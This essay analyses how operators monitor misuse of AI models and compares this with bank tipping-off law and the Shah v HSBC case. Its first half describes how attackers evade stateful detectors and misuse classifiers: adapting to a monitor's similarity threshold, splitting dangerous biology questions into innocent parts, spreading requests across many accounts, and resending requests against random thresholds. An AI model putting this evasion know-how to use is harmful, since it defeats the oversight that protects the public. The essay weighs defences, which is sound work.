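Chen and colleagues set their detector's threshold so that a random stream of ordinary images would trigger it 0.1% of the time. One standard attack took about 14,700 queries to succeed and triggered the detector 288 times, which would mean about 288 cancelled accounts. The best attack they could design against the detector still triggered it 97 times and succeeded in only 76% of attempts. To avoid detection entirely, even an attacker who knew in advance which queries would raise an alarm would have to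 pay for harmless ones to push the suspicious ones out of the stored history. Chen and colleagues estimated that this would cost about $1,500 per successful image, compared with $20 without a detector, assuming a history of 10,000 queries and the prices of the time.

A detector that keeps a separate query history for each account has to start again with each new account. *Blacklight* (2020) pointed out that this favours a persistent attacker with many accounts, and later detectors pooled everyone's queries. For this reason, *MalProtect* (2023), which applies the idea to malware detection, does not distinguish between users.

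Similar queries are also an imperfect sign of bad intent. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which are alike but harmless. Honest users produce the same pattern when they keep rewording a refused request, so withholding reasons makes the operator's monitor less accurate.

### The monitor is an oracle too

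*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that the protection these detectors gave depended on attackers not adapting. The detectors had seemed very strong for a few years, and *Blacklight* had stopped every standard attack that researchers tried. But each rejected query or banned account reveals something about how similar queries can be before the monitor reacts, so an attacker can learn that limit and stay just inside it. Against each of the four detectors tested, at least one adapted attack succeeded 99% of the time or more.

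The extra queries cost between $1 and $18 at commercial prices. Attackers defeated Chen and colleagues' detector, which bans accounts, using between 2 and 21 accounts, partly because newer attacks needed far fewer queries than those of 2019. Making *Blacklight* stricter raised its false positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, and every adapted attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Most of the tests used images, but in a preliminary test on film reviews, an adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time against a monitor that had completely stopped the standard attack.

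An operator that adds a monitor therefore has a second secret to protect, and every visible action the monitor takes reveals part of it. Feng and colleagues' results give reason to distrust any figure for a monitor's success that was measured only against attackers who were not trying to evade it.

### Monitoring what a user is trying to do

A decomposition attack splits a dangerous question into innocent-looking parts, which need not resemble one another. For a language model, it is therefore often more useful to check whether a user's requests add up to something dangerous than whether they are similar. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this, using 50 questions about dangerous biology chosen from 4,800 generated candidates. Safety-trained models refused these 50, weaker models got them wrong, and several strong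 models without those safeguards agreed on the answers. GPT-5 answered 1.3% of them correctly when asked directly, because it refused nearly all of them. When a weaker model split the questions into parts and assembled the answers, the figure rose to about 51%.

Checking the parts one at a time worked badly. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier from Meta, had an AUC of 0.60. AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Training Llama Guard on examples of the same attack raised its AUC to 0.76.

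Brown and colleagues then extended the monitor to track each user across prompts. It rates how suspicious every prompt is and keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious ones, however old they are. With each new prompt, a language model reads the saved ones together and labels the user harmful or harmless. The operator refuses further requests from users labeled harmful. With the larger model Llama-3-70B doing the labeling, the score rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With the retrained Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the benefit depends largely on how well the model can connect separate requests.

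An AUC of 0.86 is far too low for automatic bans when almost all users are innocent. The monitor did worse when harmful requests were a small part of a user's traffic, and could then catch attackers only by flagging many more harmless users. It also relies on the operator being able to trace all of a person's requests to that person.

### Why many accounts hurt

Suppose a monitor has a 5% chance of catching each harmful request, and a project needs 60 such requests. If they all come from one account and the operator bans it at the first detection, the chance that the project finishes undetected is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If the requests come from 60 accounts, the operator will ban about three of them and the other 57 requests will go through. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, but when each request comes from a separate account, each detection stops only one request.

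The obvious response is to look for groups of accounts. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested how well this works when the operator has only the queries and can't link accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses. The attackers there are trying to copy a model by collecting its answers, not probing a misuse classifier, but they also have to choose how many accounts to use.

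Khilar used WildChat, the public collection of conversations that Cunningham and colleagues also used. In a given week, Khilar replaced 50 accounts with simulated colluders, who each sent about as many queries as an ordinary user. The monitor summarised every account's topics, looked for a group whose topics differed from normal traffic in the same way, and compared that group with the most distinctive groups from past weeks. Khilar developed the method on about a million messages, then ran it once, unchanged, on 17 later weeks.

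When the colluders sent questions from a set of maths problems, the group monitors detected them in 86% to 100% of tests. The monitors raised a false alarm in about 2% of tests without a campaign, twice the rate Khilar had aimed for. In earlier tests, monitors that looked at one account at a time caught essentially none of these campaigns. When the colluders also sent ordinary questions, one version of the group monitor still caught 50% to 96% of campaigns, and the other two versions caught none.

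These rates make the monitors look better than they would in practice, because colluders made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test. Khilar found no usable detector once the share fell to 2.5% or below, and fifty colluders among 100,000 accounts would be only 0.05%. The monitors also use past traffic to define what is normal, and a patient attacker can distort that record.

Honest users also sometimes act in groups. Students with the same homework ask the same questions, and a company may run one script from several accounts. The monitor can detect a campaign only if it stands out more than the most distinctive innocent group that week. When Khilar simulated a team using ten accounts to run a standard maths test on the model, the three monitors raised an alarm in 87% to 100% of tests, as often as for the campaigns. Someone would have to review each alarm before acting on it, and probably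 ask the team what it was doing.

The monitoring reduced what attackers gained. Campaigns that escaped every detector improved a small copied model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did, although Khilar tested only one such model on one maths benchmark. But some attackers can spend a great deal. Khilar cites an Anthropic report of a copying campaign that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which would cost $480,000 at $20 each. In another campaign, 5,380 accounts forwarded requests from real customers at about six per account per day. If such requests are statistically the same as those of ordinary users, no monitor that uses only the queries can tell the two apart.

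Probing a misuse classifier should be somewhat easier to detect than copying a model, because probing triggers the classifier's flags and copying doesn't have to. But probing may also take far fewer queries, which would make it harder to detect. Khilar's experiment doesn't settle which effect is larger.

### Who pays for a refusal?

An operator can also charge for refusals, as Anthropic does for developers who use its models through the API. If a classifier refuses a request before the model produces any output, the developer pays the normal rate when the stated category is biology, help with developing competing AI models, or attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning. Refusals for cybersecurity, for other harms or without a named category are free at that stage. All of these refusals count against the developer's rate limit. Anthropic says the aim is to "disrupt attempts to circumvent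 Anthropic's safeguards at scale", and it charges for the categories in which it measured few false positives as of September 2026.

The rule charges for each flagged request but still shows the user the decision and its category. Without it, a prober would pay nothing to learn that a request was blocked. The charge probably adds little to the total bill, though. If a short refused request costs one cent, the 5,000 flags in the cost model add $50 to the $5,000 for accounts. The charge matters more if requests are long or the attacker has found a cheap supply of accounts.

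Anthropic's billing rules make no exception for mistaken flags, so developers can pay for refusals of harmless requests. Its documentation says that beneficial life-sciences work can trigger the biology category and that harmless machine-learning work can trigger the category for competing models. A developer who has set up a fallback to another model pays for the refused request, if its category is charged, and again for the other model's answer. If the refusal arrives partway through an answer, the developer pays for the request and the output so far, whatever the category. The developer may also be paying for a request that a customer wrote.

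A low volume of false positives protects honest customers less than it seems to, because most flags can still be wrong if harmful requests are even rarer. A toxicologist whose legitimate question falls within the classifier's intended scope would also pay for the refusal, but Anthropic's error figures would not count it. Automatically refunding customers who appeal successfully would fix part of this and return little money to probers, who are unlikely to appeal 5,000 times.

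### Waiting before a ban

If an operator bans an account the moment its monitor detects something, the user can infer that the latest request caused the ban. Chen and colleagues suggested waiting for a random number of further queries before banning the account, so that the cause is harder to identify. They also calculated that, with immediate bans, an attacker who makes the best use of each query learns roughly 5.6 bits of information about the monitor's similarity test per account.

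Suppose the operator instead bans accounts only when their total number of queries reaches a power of two, such as 64, 128 or 256. If no user sends more than about a million queries, there are at most 21 possible moments for a ban, so a ban reveals at most 4.4 bits. The drawback is that an attacker may get up to twice as many queries out of each account. A finer schedule, in which each possible ban point is 10% later than the one before, allows at most 10% more queries. Against the best attack in the study, the number of accounts needed would fall from 97 to about 88. Chen and colleagues calculate an upper limit of 6.7 bits per ban for this schedule. That limit covers any strategy, so it can't be compared directly with the 5.6 bits for immediate bans, and they give no comparable figure.

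Delaying a ban hides why the account was banned, but a prober still sees the answers to individual requests, which are what they mainly want. The operator also can't safely keep answering dangerous questions during the wait, so it would have to block those at once and postpone only the ban.

For an honest user, a delayed ban is worse than an immediate one. A researcher who loses her account on Thursday over something she asked on Monday can't tell which request to explain, and a warning during those three days would have let her stop. OpenAI usually gives developers who use GPT-5 a week of grace, starting with a warning email. The warning gives an attacker more information, but it also gives an honest developer time to fix the problem and keep the account.

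### Random thresholds

An operator could also vary the threshold at random. Suppose a classifier blocks at a score of 0.80 on average, but draws a new threshold between 0.75 and 0.85 for every request. A request that scores 0.78 will then be blocked 30% of the time, so a single answer gives the prober little information about how its score compares with the average threshold. The prober can send the same request 100 times to estimate the blocking rate to within about ten percentage points. The 30 or so flags would cost about $30 in the cost model, whereas with a fixed threshold one answer would show whether the request scored above or below it. Random thresholds therefore make the search slower and more expensive, but the prober can still find the boundary.

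A random threshold also creates a weakness. A fixed threshold of 0.80 would always block a dangerous request that scores 0.84, but the random one lets it through 10% of the time. Someone who sends it ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Feng and colleagues raised a similar objection to monitors that return random answers. They argued that an attacker can learn to recognise them, and may get the wrong answer they wanted by asking twice.

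If each account kept one randomly drawn threshold, an attacker would gain nothing by resending the same request, and what they learned on one account would be less reliable on the next. But two colleagues could send the same harmless question and get different results, for no reason that either could discover or contest. If the threshold were redrawn for every request, honest users couldn't tell whether a rewording had helped or they had just been lucky, and support staff couldn't reproduce the fault.

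Khilar tried randomness for another purpose, to find out whether suspicious accounts belong together. The operator slows down a suspected group in randomly chosen weeks and watches whether the work moves to other accounts. In simulations, this caught every campaign that moved its work, but it also flagged 82% to 98% of honest teams that had backup accounts. The test took twelve weeks, during which any innocent members of the group had slower service for no reason they could see.

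## Why may a bank not tell a customer that it has reported them?

Once a bank has reported a customer to the authorities on suspicion of crime, the law in most countries forbids it to tell the customer, whereas an AI company that slows down a suspicious account can choose whether to say why. A bank employee who reveals the report commits the offence of tipping off and can go to prison. Britain and the United States call the confidential report a suspicious activity report, and Australia calls it a suspicious matter report.

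These laws are the closest thing to a legal ban on telling people about a flag. But they protect the report and any investigation that follows, and much of how banks detect suspicious customers is public.

### From an alert to a report

A financial intelligence unit is an agency that receives these reports and passes useful ones to the police. Australia's is AUSTRAC, which also regulates the firms that report to it. AUSTRAC's *Tipping off*, a guide for those firms, follows an invented customer, Sammy, through the process. For years his account has shown benefit payments, wages from a part-time job and everyday spending. Then he starts receiving many small transfers with labels such as "gift" and "tickets", withdrawing large amounts of cash and spending at expensive shops.

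1. The bank's monitoring system flags the transactions as unusual.
2. The financial crime team compares them with what the bank already knows about Sammy and decides to find out more.
3. A staff member phones him to ask what the payments are for. She says the bank has to follow up on any significant change in account activity.
4. His explanation doesn't match the bank's information, and his behaviour fits published signs of laundering drug money. The bank decides that it has reasonable grounds for suspicion and sends AUSTRAC a report within three business days.
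5. From then on, the bank has to deal with Sammy without revealing the report.

American banks have longer to file a report. eCFR's *Reports Required To Be Made By Banks* sets a limit of 30 days after the bank detects the facts, or 60 if it had no suspect at first. The duty covers transactions of at least $5,000 that the bank has reason to suspect involve criminal money or an attempt to evade the reporting rules. It also covers transactions that are out of character for the customer, if the bank knows of no reasonable explanation. A bank may therefore have to report a customer over a payment that the customer could have explained.

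### What the secrecy protects

Suspects who learn of a report can move their money, destroy records, warn associates or change their methods. In another of AUSTRAC's examples, a pub regular called Thomas starts feeding large amounts of cash into gambling machines and cashing out without playing. Two staff members discuss reporting him in front of a colleague who is friendly with him and has not been trained on the subject. The colleague tells Thomas, who stops coming to the pub and moves to another state.

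Investigators may want a suspect to carry on as usual, so Australia has designed a "keep open notice", which the police can send to a bank when they want a suspect's account left open. *Broader reforms to simplify, clarify and modernise the regime*, a 2024 consultation paper from the Attorney-General's Department, gives the example of John, whom the police suspect of laundering drug money. His bank is also suspicious and might otherwise have closed his account, but it keeps the account open after receiving a notice. It doesn't re-check John's identity, because that could alert him, and instead searches outside sources for the origin of his wealth. The police arrest him four months later. The paper proposed that a notice last six months, with two possible extensions, and that banks be free to ignore it.

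A classifier loses this advantage when it refuses a request, because the user sees the refusal. The comparison with banking is closest when an AI company reports a user to the police but continues to serve that user.

Governments also give reasons for secrecy other than protecting investigations. The December 2022 version of AUSTRAC's *Tipping off* mentions keeping the identity of the person who made the report confidential. Customers who learn of a report may well be able to guess which teller or manager was responsible for it, and some of those customers are dangerous. The guidance also cites the customer's own privacy and reputation, since a suspicion is not proof and the customer may even be the victim of the crime. This is a good reason not to tell the customer's employer or a journalist, but it doesn't justify keeping the report from the customer, whose reputation doesn't suffer from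 hearing about it privately. Secrecy towards the customer therefore has to be justified by the danger to investigations and to staff.

### Must a disclosure do any harm?

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body, sets the international standards against money laundering. Its Recommendation 21 asks countries to prohibit financial institutions and their staff from disclosing that they are filing a suspicious transaction report or related information, and to protect them from liability if they report in good faith. The recommendation isn't itself law, but the Task Force assesses countries' compliance and can put those that fall short on a "grey list", which may deter foreign investors.

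The most important difference between countries' bans is whether a disclosure is a crime only if it threatens an investigation.

| Law | What a firm may not reveal | Must it threaten an investigation? | Longest prison term |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, section 333A | That someone has made a report, or that a money-laundering investigation is under way or under consideration | Yes, it must be likely to prejudice one | 2 years |
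| US, section 5318(g)(2) | That it has reported a transaction, or anything that would reveal this | No | 5 years |
| EU, Article 73 (from July 2027) | That it is assessing or has assessed a customer's transactions for suspicion, that it is reporting them, or that an analysis may follow | No | Left to national law |
| Australia, until March 2025 | The report, or anything from which someone could reasonably infer it | No | 2 years |
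| Australia, since March 2025 | Information about the report | Yes, if it would or could reasonably be expected to prejudice one | 2 years |

Section 333A of the UK's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002* applies to businesses in the regulated sector, which includes banks, casinos and many solicitors. The prosecution has to prove that a person disclosed a report or an investigation, that the disclosure was likely to prejudice an investigation, and that the person got the information in the course of that business. A person who neither knew nor suspected that the disclosure was likely to prejudice an investigation commits no offence. The Law Society's *Tipping off and prejudicing an investigation* explains that a separate offence, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, also covers people outside the regulated sector who endanger a money-laundering investigation.

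The American statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *31 U.S.C. § 5318*, has no such test. A bank employee who tells a customer about a report breaks the law even if the authorities lost interest in it years ago. Someone who does so wilfully risks a fine of up to $250,000. The statute protects banks from being sued for failing to notify the customer. A bank that receives a subpoena for a report must refuse to produce it and must inform FinCEN, the US financial intelligence unit.

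The American rule is quite narrow in another respect, because the regulation exempts the underlying facts, transactions and documents from the ban, provided that nobody involved learns of the report. On that wording, a bank may ask a customer about four cash deposits that it has reported, as long as it doesn't reveal the report. It may also include the facts in a former employee's reference, on the same condition.

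The EU's Article 73 is part of a regulation adopted in 2024 that applies from 10 July 2027. Until then, national laws based on a 2015 directive contain a similar ban. Unlike the other laws, Article 73 covers the bank's assessment as well as its report. Read literally, it forbids a bank from telling customers that it checked their transactions for signs of crime and found none.

All these laws let firms talk to the authorities and, to varying degrees, to other companies in the same group. The UK, the EU and Australia also let lawyers, and in some cases accountants, but not banks, speak to a client to dissuade them from committing a crime. In the Law Society's example, a solicitor discovers that a client selling a restaurant business may owe tax. He can discuss his report with the client, because the aim is to stop the client from going ahead unlawfully. If another client is angry about a delay,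 the solicitor can't tell him that a report caused it, because the explanation wouldn't be an attempt to prevent a crime.

### The solicitor who told his client

Courts have rarely had to apply the British test. In July 2026, the Court of Appeal gave the first appeal ruling on the part of section 333A that concerns investigations, in *R v William Osmond*. According to the Law Gazette, Osmond is believed to be the first solicitor prosecuted for tipping off.

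In June 2018 an investigator from the Serious Fraud Office phoned Osmond about £4 million that had passed through his firm's client account towards the purchase of a house in Mayfair. Osmond told the client about it the next day, and a week after the investigator's call he flew to Malta to discuss it with him. They then worked out together how to answer the investigators' questions. A jury convicted Osmond in 2023 of tipping off and of forging a letter he had given the investigators. He received a nine-month suspended sentence for both offences.

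His lawyers argued that nobody had shown any harm to the investigation, since his answers might have been the same without the client's help. The court replied that the prosecution didn't have to prove actual harm, because the jury had to decide whether harm was likely at the time of the disclosure. It added that telling the target of an investigation is "inherently likely" to prejudice it, because evidence may disappear or the offender may try to escape justice.

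The wider investigation into a mining company was already public. The prosecution accepted that a disclosure has to tell the recipient something new, so it relied only on the unknown inquiry into the house. The same disclosure can therefore be criminal or harmless depending on what the recipient already knows. Similarly, a would-be poisoner learns less from a notice that names biology than a confused programmer does.

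If telling suspects is nearly always likely to cause harm, a prejudice test will rarely allow a bank to tell them. British and American bank customers are in much the same position while an investigation is still possible, although the two countries' rules are worded differently. The test matters more for disclosures to other people and for what a firm can say once an investigation is over.

### Why Australia changed its test

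Until March 2025, an Australian firm could not disclose that it had reported a customer or was required to, or disclose anything from which someone could reasonably infer this. The ban applied even when a disclosure could do no damage, but Parliament had made exceptions for particular cases. In 2021, for example, Parliament let firms share reports with external auditors and with some foreign members of the same corporate group.

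The Attorney-General's Department concluded that the offence was too complicated and out of step with modern business. It prohibited a lot of legitimate information sharing, including some that would help firms recognise criminals. The department argued that protecting investigations should not get in the way of preventing crime. The law firm MinterEllison's *Imminent changes to tipping off prohibitions in AML/CTF Act* describes how the ban often kept banks from showing reports to consultants they had hired to review their past reporting or fix its faults.

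Schedule 5 of the *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Amendment Act 2024* replaced the tipping-off offence. It is now an offence to disclose information about a report if doing so "would or could reasonably be expected to prejudice an investigation". The investigation need not have started, and AUSTRAC tells firms to consider the effect on one that might begin later. AUSTRAC also says that a person can commit the offence without knowing that the disclosure will do damage.

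In *Anti-Money Laundering and Counter-Terrorism Financing Amendment Bill 2024*, a briefing for members of parliament, Gibson (2024) counted nine exceptions to the old offence and two to the new one. A harmless disclosure, which needed an exception to be legal under the old law, is no longer an offence. One remaining exception lets lawyers and accountants dissuade clients from crime, and the other lets reporting firms share information with each other. The second could not operate without further regulations, and AUSTRAC was still waiting for them in December 2025. The new offence also expressly covers people who have left the firm.

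The main objection was that the new test is vague. According to the Senate committee report (Parliament of Australia, *Matters raised in evidence*), the Law Council, which represents lawyers, wanted the law itself to include examples of what would prejudice an investigation. In response to a broader call for specific exceptions, the department argued that a list would make people doubt whether anything not on it was allowed. It left the examples to the explanatory documents and AUSTRAC's guidance. The banks' association supported the reform and asked for it to start sooner, and the committee recommended moving the start date from March 2026 to 31 March 2025.

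The change mainly helps firms share information with one another. In the department's example, telling a suspect about a report would still be tipping off, but telling another company in the group would not. The change also helps some customers. If a report concerns a scam or a stolen identity, the firm can give the victim information that helps them recover their money, as long as this doesn't endanger an investigation. AUSTRAC also says that a disclosure is unlikely to prejudice an investigation that has finished, so a bank may then be free to tell the customer about the report, although the offence doesn't require it to.

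The UK is stricter in practice about what a firm may say later. The Gambling Commission's *Tipping off, or prejudicing an investigation* says that casinos can't tell a customer afterwards that a report delayed a transaction, unless the police or the National Crime Agency agree or a court allows it.

### A bank that stops asking questions

AUSTRAC's *Tipping off examples*, written under the old law in 2022, shows how the offence can change a bank's behaviour. A customer called Henry deposits $200,000 in cash at Zee Bank. A teller asks where it came from, and Henry, who seems flustered, says it is wages. The amount doesn't fit what the bank knows about him. The teller decides not to ask anything else and flags the transaction.

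Zee Bank reports Henry, and the rules then require it to investigate him more closely because he is under suspicion. It decides that any direct contact could tip him off, so it checks his identity again through an electronic service, looks through his past transactions and watches whether the cash moves on quickly. These checks reveal more suspicious activity, and the bank files a second report. Senior managers decide to keep him as a customer and continue monitoring him, but to withdraw the bank's services if the activity continues.

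If Henry is a criminal, the bank has learned more about him without alerting him. But if he was merely nervous and had an innocent explanation, nobody will ask him for it. He can't send the bank a contract or a letter from his employer, because he doesn't know that anyone needs one. The bank gives up evidence that might have cleared him and may keep reporting him.

A second example in the same guidance shows why the first teller was so careful. A customer called Sam brings $150,000 in cash to a credit union and says he inherited it from his aunt. The teller asks why anyone would pay out an inheritance in cash, says he thinks Sam is being dishonest and implies that Sam is a criminal. Sam takes the money and leaves. AUSTRAC considered this a breach, even though the credit union hadn't yet filed a report, because Sam could infer that it would. In AUSTRAC's view, the teller should have accepted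 the story and flagged the transaction.

In the newer guidance, Sammy's bank phones him with questions. The reform doesn't fully explain this, because the old guidance also allowed banks to question customers, even after forming a suspicion. Sammy's bank also called before it had decided that he was suspicious, while Zee Bank had already reported Henry. A bank that wants the customer's side of the story has good reason to ask early, while it can still truthfully say that it is only checking.

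### Making the question look ordinary

AUSTRAC suggests that firms use standard forms and scripts when they contact customers. If customers who are not under suspicion get the same phone call, a customer can't tell from the call whether they are suspected. Secure web servers use a similar defence when they send the same error alert whatever went wrong.

Suppose a bank phones 1,000 customers about unusual activity and then reports 50 of them. A customer who knows these figures can infer only a 5% chance of a report from the call. If the bank phoned only the 50 people it had decided to report, the call would reveal the report. Phoning the other 950 helps hide which customers are reported, and it also benefits those 950 by giving them a chance to explain the activity. OpenAI's safety notices work in a similar way when they tell users that a notice doesn't by itself mean they broke the rules.

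A delay is harder to disguise. The Law Society describes Ms B, an innocent businesswoman whose deal has stalled. Her solicitor notices that the other side's solicitor is stressed, and guesses that he has made a report and is waiting for official permission to proceed. Ms B demands an explanation. Her solicitor isn't allowed to share his guess if it might prejudice an investigation, so he has to tell her politely that he can't help and can't say why. He can send her to a litigation lawyer, who is allowed to tell her what has probably happened because the rule doesn't cover lawyers working outside the regulated sector.

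### What a bank can still say

The law on reporting and many of the warning signs are public, including the $5,000 threshold in the American regulation. The US statute requires FinCEN to publish information about patterns of money laundering at least twice a year, including descriptions of the techniques and, where appropriate, data that banks can adapt for their algorithms. AUSTRAC publishes signs of particular crimes, which Sammy's bank used to interpret his behaviour. Criminals can read all of this, but the authorities accept that risk because thousands of firms need to know what to look for.

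A bank can also close an account, which the customer will notice. AUSTRAC advises the bank to give a genuine reason that doesn't reveal its suspicion. It might say that the customer's activities are outside the risks it is willing to take, that they didn't answer its questions satisfactorily, or that it doesn't want to pay for the extra controls their account would need. Each of these can be true and still leave out the suspicion, which is the reason the customer would most want to contest.

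A bank can't easily tell a customer what triggered a report. The law requires banks to report suspected crimes, so telling a customer about the suspicion is almost the same as telling them about the report. If the bank listed the deposits that worried it, the customer might work out both. AUSTRAC therefore warns firms not to tell customers about either the suspicion or the report.

An AI company doesn't report every flagged request to the police, so a user who learns that a sentence about toxins triggered a classifier can't conclude that anyone is investigating them. Tipping-off law is therefore a strong precedent for not telling a user about a police referral while an investigation is possible, but a much weaker one for refusing to explain an ordinary block, unless the company reports so many of its flags that the explanation would reveal the referral.

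## What recourse does an innocent bank customer have without an explanation?

A customer wrongly reported by a bank can't contest the report, because the bank isn't allowed to admit that it exists. The customer can still sue the bank over the consequences. Jayesh Shah sued HSBC in 2007, and his case, which took almost five years, shows how far such a lawsuit can get.

### The bank that held $28 million

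Shah was a businessman based in Zimbabwe who had been a customer of HSBC's private bank in London since 2002. In July 2006 he moved about $28 million to HSBC from Crédit Agricole in Geneva. He told his account manager that someone was trying to get into his Swiss account and that he would soon want to send the money back. On 20 September he asked HSBC to return it. The next day the bank said it couldn't, because it was "complying with its UK statutory obligations".

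HSBC had reported him. A British bank that suspects that money came from crime risks prosecution if it moves the money without official consent, so it files a suspicious activity report, asks for consent and waits. If the authorities don't refuse within seven working days, the bank must carry out the customer's instruction. If they refuse, they have another 31 days to get a court order freezing the money.

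The bank asked for consent to four of Shah's payments.

| Amount | Shah's instruction | Official consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $28,807,432.88 | 20 September 2006 | 2 October | 3 October |
| $7,282.50 | 26 September 2006 | None, as Shah cancelled on 29 September | Never made |
| $8,904,910.65 | 6 February 2007 | 14 February | 15 February |
| £457,956.66 | 28 February 2007 | 2 March | 5 March |

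The delays were short, but the smallest payment, $7,282.50, caused the most trouble. The High Court's trial judgment, *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), records that Shah owed this money to a former employee, who went unpaid and told the Zimbabwean police that Shah was suspected of money laundering in Britain. The police searched Shah's home and office. Zimbabwe's central bank then asked him for full details of the British investigation.

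Shah took the central bank's letter to HSBC and asked for a short statement naming the authority he had been reported to and confirming that it had cleared him. HSBC refused. The central bank moved his investments into government securities that paid less, and later seized them for two months. Shah sued HSBC for more than $300 million.

HSBC's vague phrase may have made Shah's situation worse. The central bank wrote to him about the need to determine whether he had complied with British statutory obligations, although the obligations were HSBC's. If a notice mentions the law without specifying whose duty is involved, anyone the customer has to show it to can read it as an accusation.

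### What did HSBC have to prove?

The first judge dismissed the claim without a trial. HSBC's solicitor had stated in writing that at least three unnamed employees had been suspicious of each payment, and Shah did not accuse the bank of bad faith.

In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2010), the Court of Appeal sent the case to trial because the bank had to prove that it had suspected Shah, and its solicitor's statement was not enough. HSBC argued that no court would ever order it to produce its reports or call its staff as witnesses. Lord Justice Longmore replied that accepting this would give every bank "carte blanche" to refuse its customers' instructions without court scrutiny. Secrecy mattered most in the weeks when the authorities might still freeze the money. By the time of a trial, he wrote, "the dust will have settled" and the ban on tipping off would probably no longer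 be relevant. If giving evidence would put a witness in danger, the court could protect the witness or ensure that the gist of the evidence was available.

The bank had very little to prove, however, because of an earlier ruling, *K Ltd v National Westminster Bank* (2006). A company had agreed to buy mobile phones for £235,000 and resell them for £215,000, but would still make £15,000 after reclaiming £35,000 of tax. NatWest refused to pay for the phones and wouldn't say why. The Court of Appeal declined to order the payment. It held that a bank employee "either suspects or he does not", and needs no reasonable grounds for the suspicion. The employee only has to think there is a "more than fanciful" possibility of crime. In Shah's case the court therefore rejected his arguments that HSBC's suspicion was irrational, careless or mistaken. The only question left in his complaint about the delays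 was whether anyone at the bank had really held that suspicion.

The Court of Appeal also ruled on how much the bank had to show him. Clifford Chance's *Suspicious Minds* (2011), a law firm's briefing on the ruling, reports that HSBC handed over anonymised copies of its internal messages and that one judge thought this was more than it needed to disclose. A bank has to disclose enough to establish that it was suspicious when it made the report, and how much is enough depends on the case.

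At the trial, the officer who decided which reports HSBC sent to the authorities, Michael Wigley, gave evidence over six days. He said that seven things had made him suspicious:

- Colleagues who knew the customer were already suspicious.
- The money had arrived from a bank and was going straight back, which can be a sign of layering (moving money around to hide its origin).
- Shah's explanation for this seemed implausible.
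- It was the largest payment for which anyone had ever asked him to seek consent.
- The bank had had earlier concerns about the account.
- He didn't know where the money had been before Crédit Agricole.
- Shah had connections with Zimbabwe, which he believed was on a list of high-risk countries.

Several of these reasons looked weak under cross-examination. Wigley accepted that he would have known Shah's explanation was true if he had spoken to the account manager, and that nothing in an earlier report, from 2004, suggested that Shah had laundered money. He also agreed that his own report was very poorly worded. The judge still had no doubt that Wigley had honestly suspected the money was criminal, so HSBC had been entitled to hold the payments.

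The court examined a secret decision closely years later, apparently without harming any investigation. But it tested only whether HSBC's suspicion was honest. HSBC won even though both sides agreed by the time of the trial that the money did not come from crime.

The evidence also revealed mistakes that the need for secrecy doesn't excuse. Wigley could have checked Shah's story with the account manager, who worked for the same bank, without alerting Shah. Wigley said the bank delayed the last two payments only because it had filed the first two reports. An AI company that checks an account more strictly because of earlier flags can compound an error in the same way, unless someone reviews the first flag.

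### Did HSBC owe him an explanation?

In 2010 the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that Shah must at some point become entitled to know more. The trial judge, Mr Justice Supperstone, later decided that HSBC had no duty to tell him. He reasoned that a bank rarely knows whether its report has led to an investigation, or whom the investigation covers, so it can't tell when an explanation would be safe. He also thought that a duty to explain would regularly force banks to reveal the basis of their suspicions, and would discourage them from reporting.

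The facts of the case support his first point. The Metropolitan Police had opened a covert investigation soon after HSBC's first report to follow the money. The detective in charge told the court that he could consent to a payment and still launch a major inquiry, and that he had known a delay would alert people. Even if Shah was innocent, an explanation could have harmed the investigation, because the police were also interested in other people and in the original source of the money. In March 2007 a detective reported that the financial records had not advanced the investigation. The judge held that HSBC had been obliged to withhold the information until July of that year.

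In June 2007 the Serious Organised Crime Agency, which received such reports at the time, told Shah's solicitors that it was not conducting a criminal investigation into him and had not done so. The judge called this misleading, because the police had been investigating him even if the agency had not. The agency normally refused to confirm or deny an investigation. It explained in its letter that if it routinely told people when there was no investigation, a refusal to comment would suggest that there was one. People under investigation could then find out by asking, much as an attacker can learn what a classifier detects by querying it.

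Shah would have lost even if HSBC had owed him an explanation. The judge found that the central bank had its own, older concerns about him and that the details he wanted from HSBC would probably not have satisfied it. HSBC could not have foreseen the seizure, and Shah could probably have paid his former employee from another source. HSBC couldn't rely on the clauses in its standard terms that excluded liability, though, because it had offered no evidence that they were reasonable. Mondaq's *High Court addresses a bank's obligations towards its customers*, an article for financial firms, advised them to add to their terms an express power to refuse instructions without giving reasons.

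A lawsuit is therefore a poor remedy for an ordinary customer. Shah could afford a trial that ran from November to March, and he learned only that the bank's suspicion had been sincere.

### How many accounts do banks close, and why?

HSBC also closed Shah's accounts, and a closure can do a customer more lasting damage than a delay of a week or two. Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), asks banks each year how many customer relationships they ended mainly because of financial crime. The FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026) gives a total of 453,230 for 2024/25, or more than 1,200 a day. That was 11% more than the year before and ten times the 45,091 reported for 2016/17.

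Part of that increase may not be real. The FCA warns that the first year's figures may be unreliable, because firms were still setting up their systems and reported on a best-endeavours basis. The figures come from about 243 firms and leave out closures for reasons other than financial crime, which the regulator doesn't routinely count. *New rules to stop banks from unfairly closing your account*, from the consumer organisation Which?, treats the 2023/24 figure of about 408,000 as the number of bank accounts closed. That figure is the number of customers dropped over financial crime, and one customer may have several accounts.

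The count also doesn't show how many of these customers had done anything wrong, because a bank can drop a customer on a suspicion that nobody ever tests. The reports themselves are similarly hard to assess. Wigley's office received about 10,000 internal reports a year and sent about 4,500 of them to the authorities, so HSBC's own reviewers stopped more than half. It is harder to tell how many of the 4,500 were useful. The reports on Shah, for example, led to a police investigation that ended without finding grounds to go further, so whether they were useful depends on whether one counts the opening of an investigation or its result.

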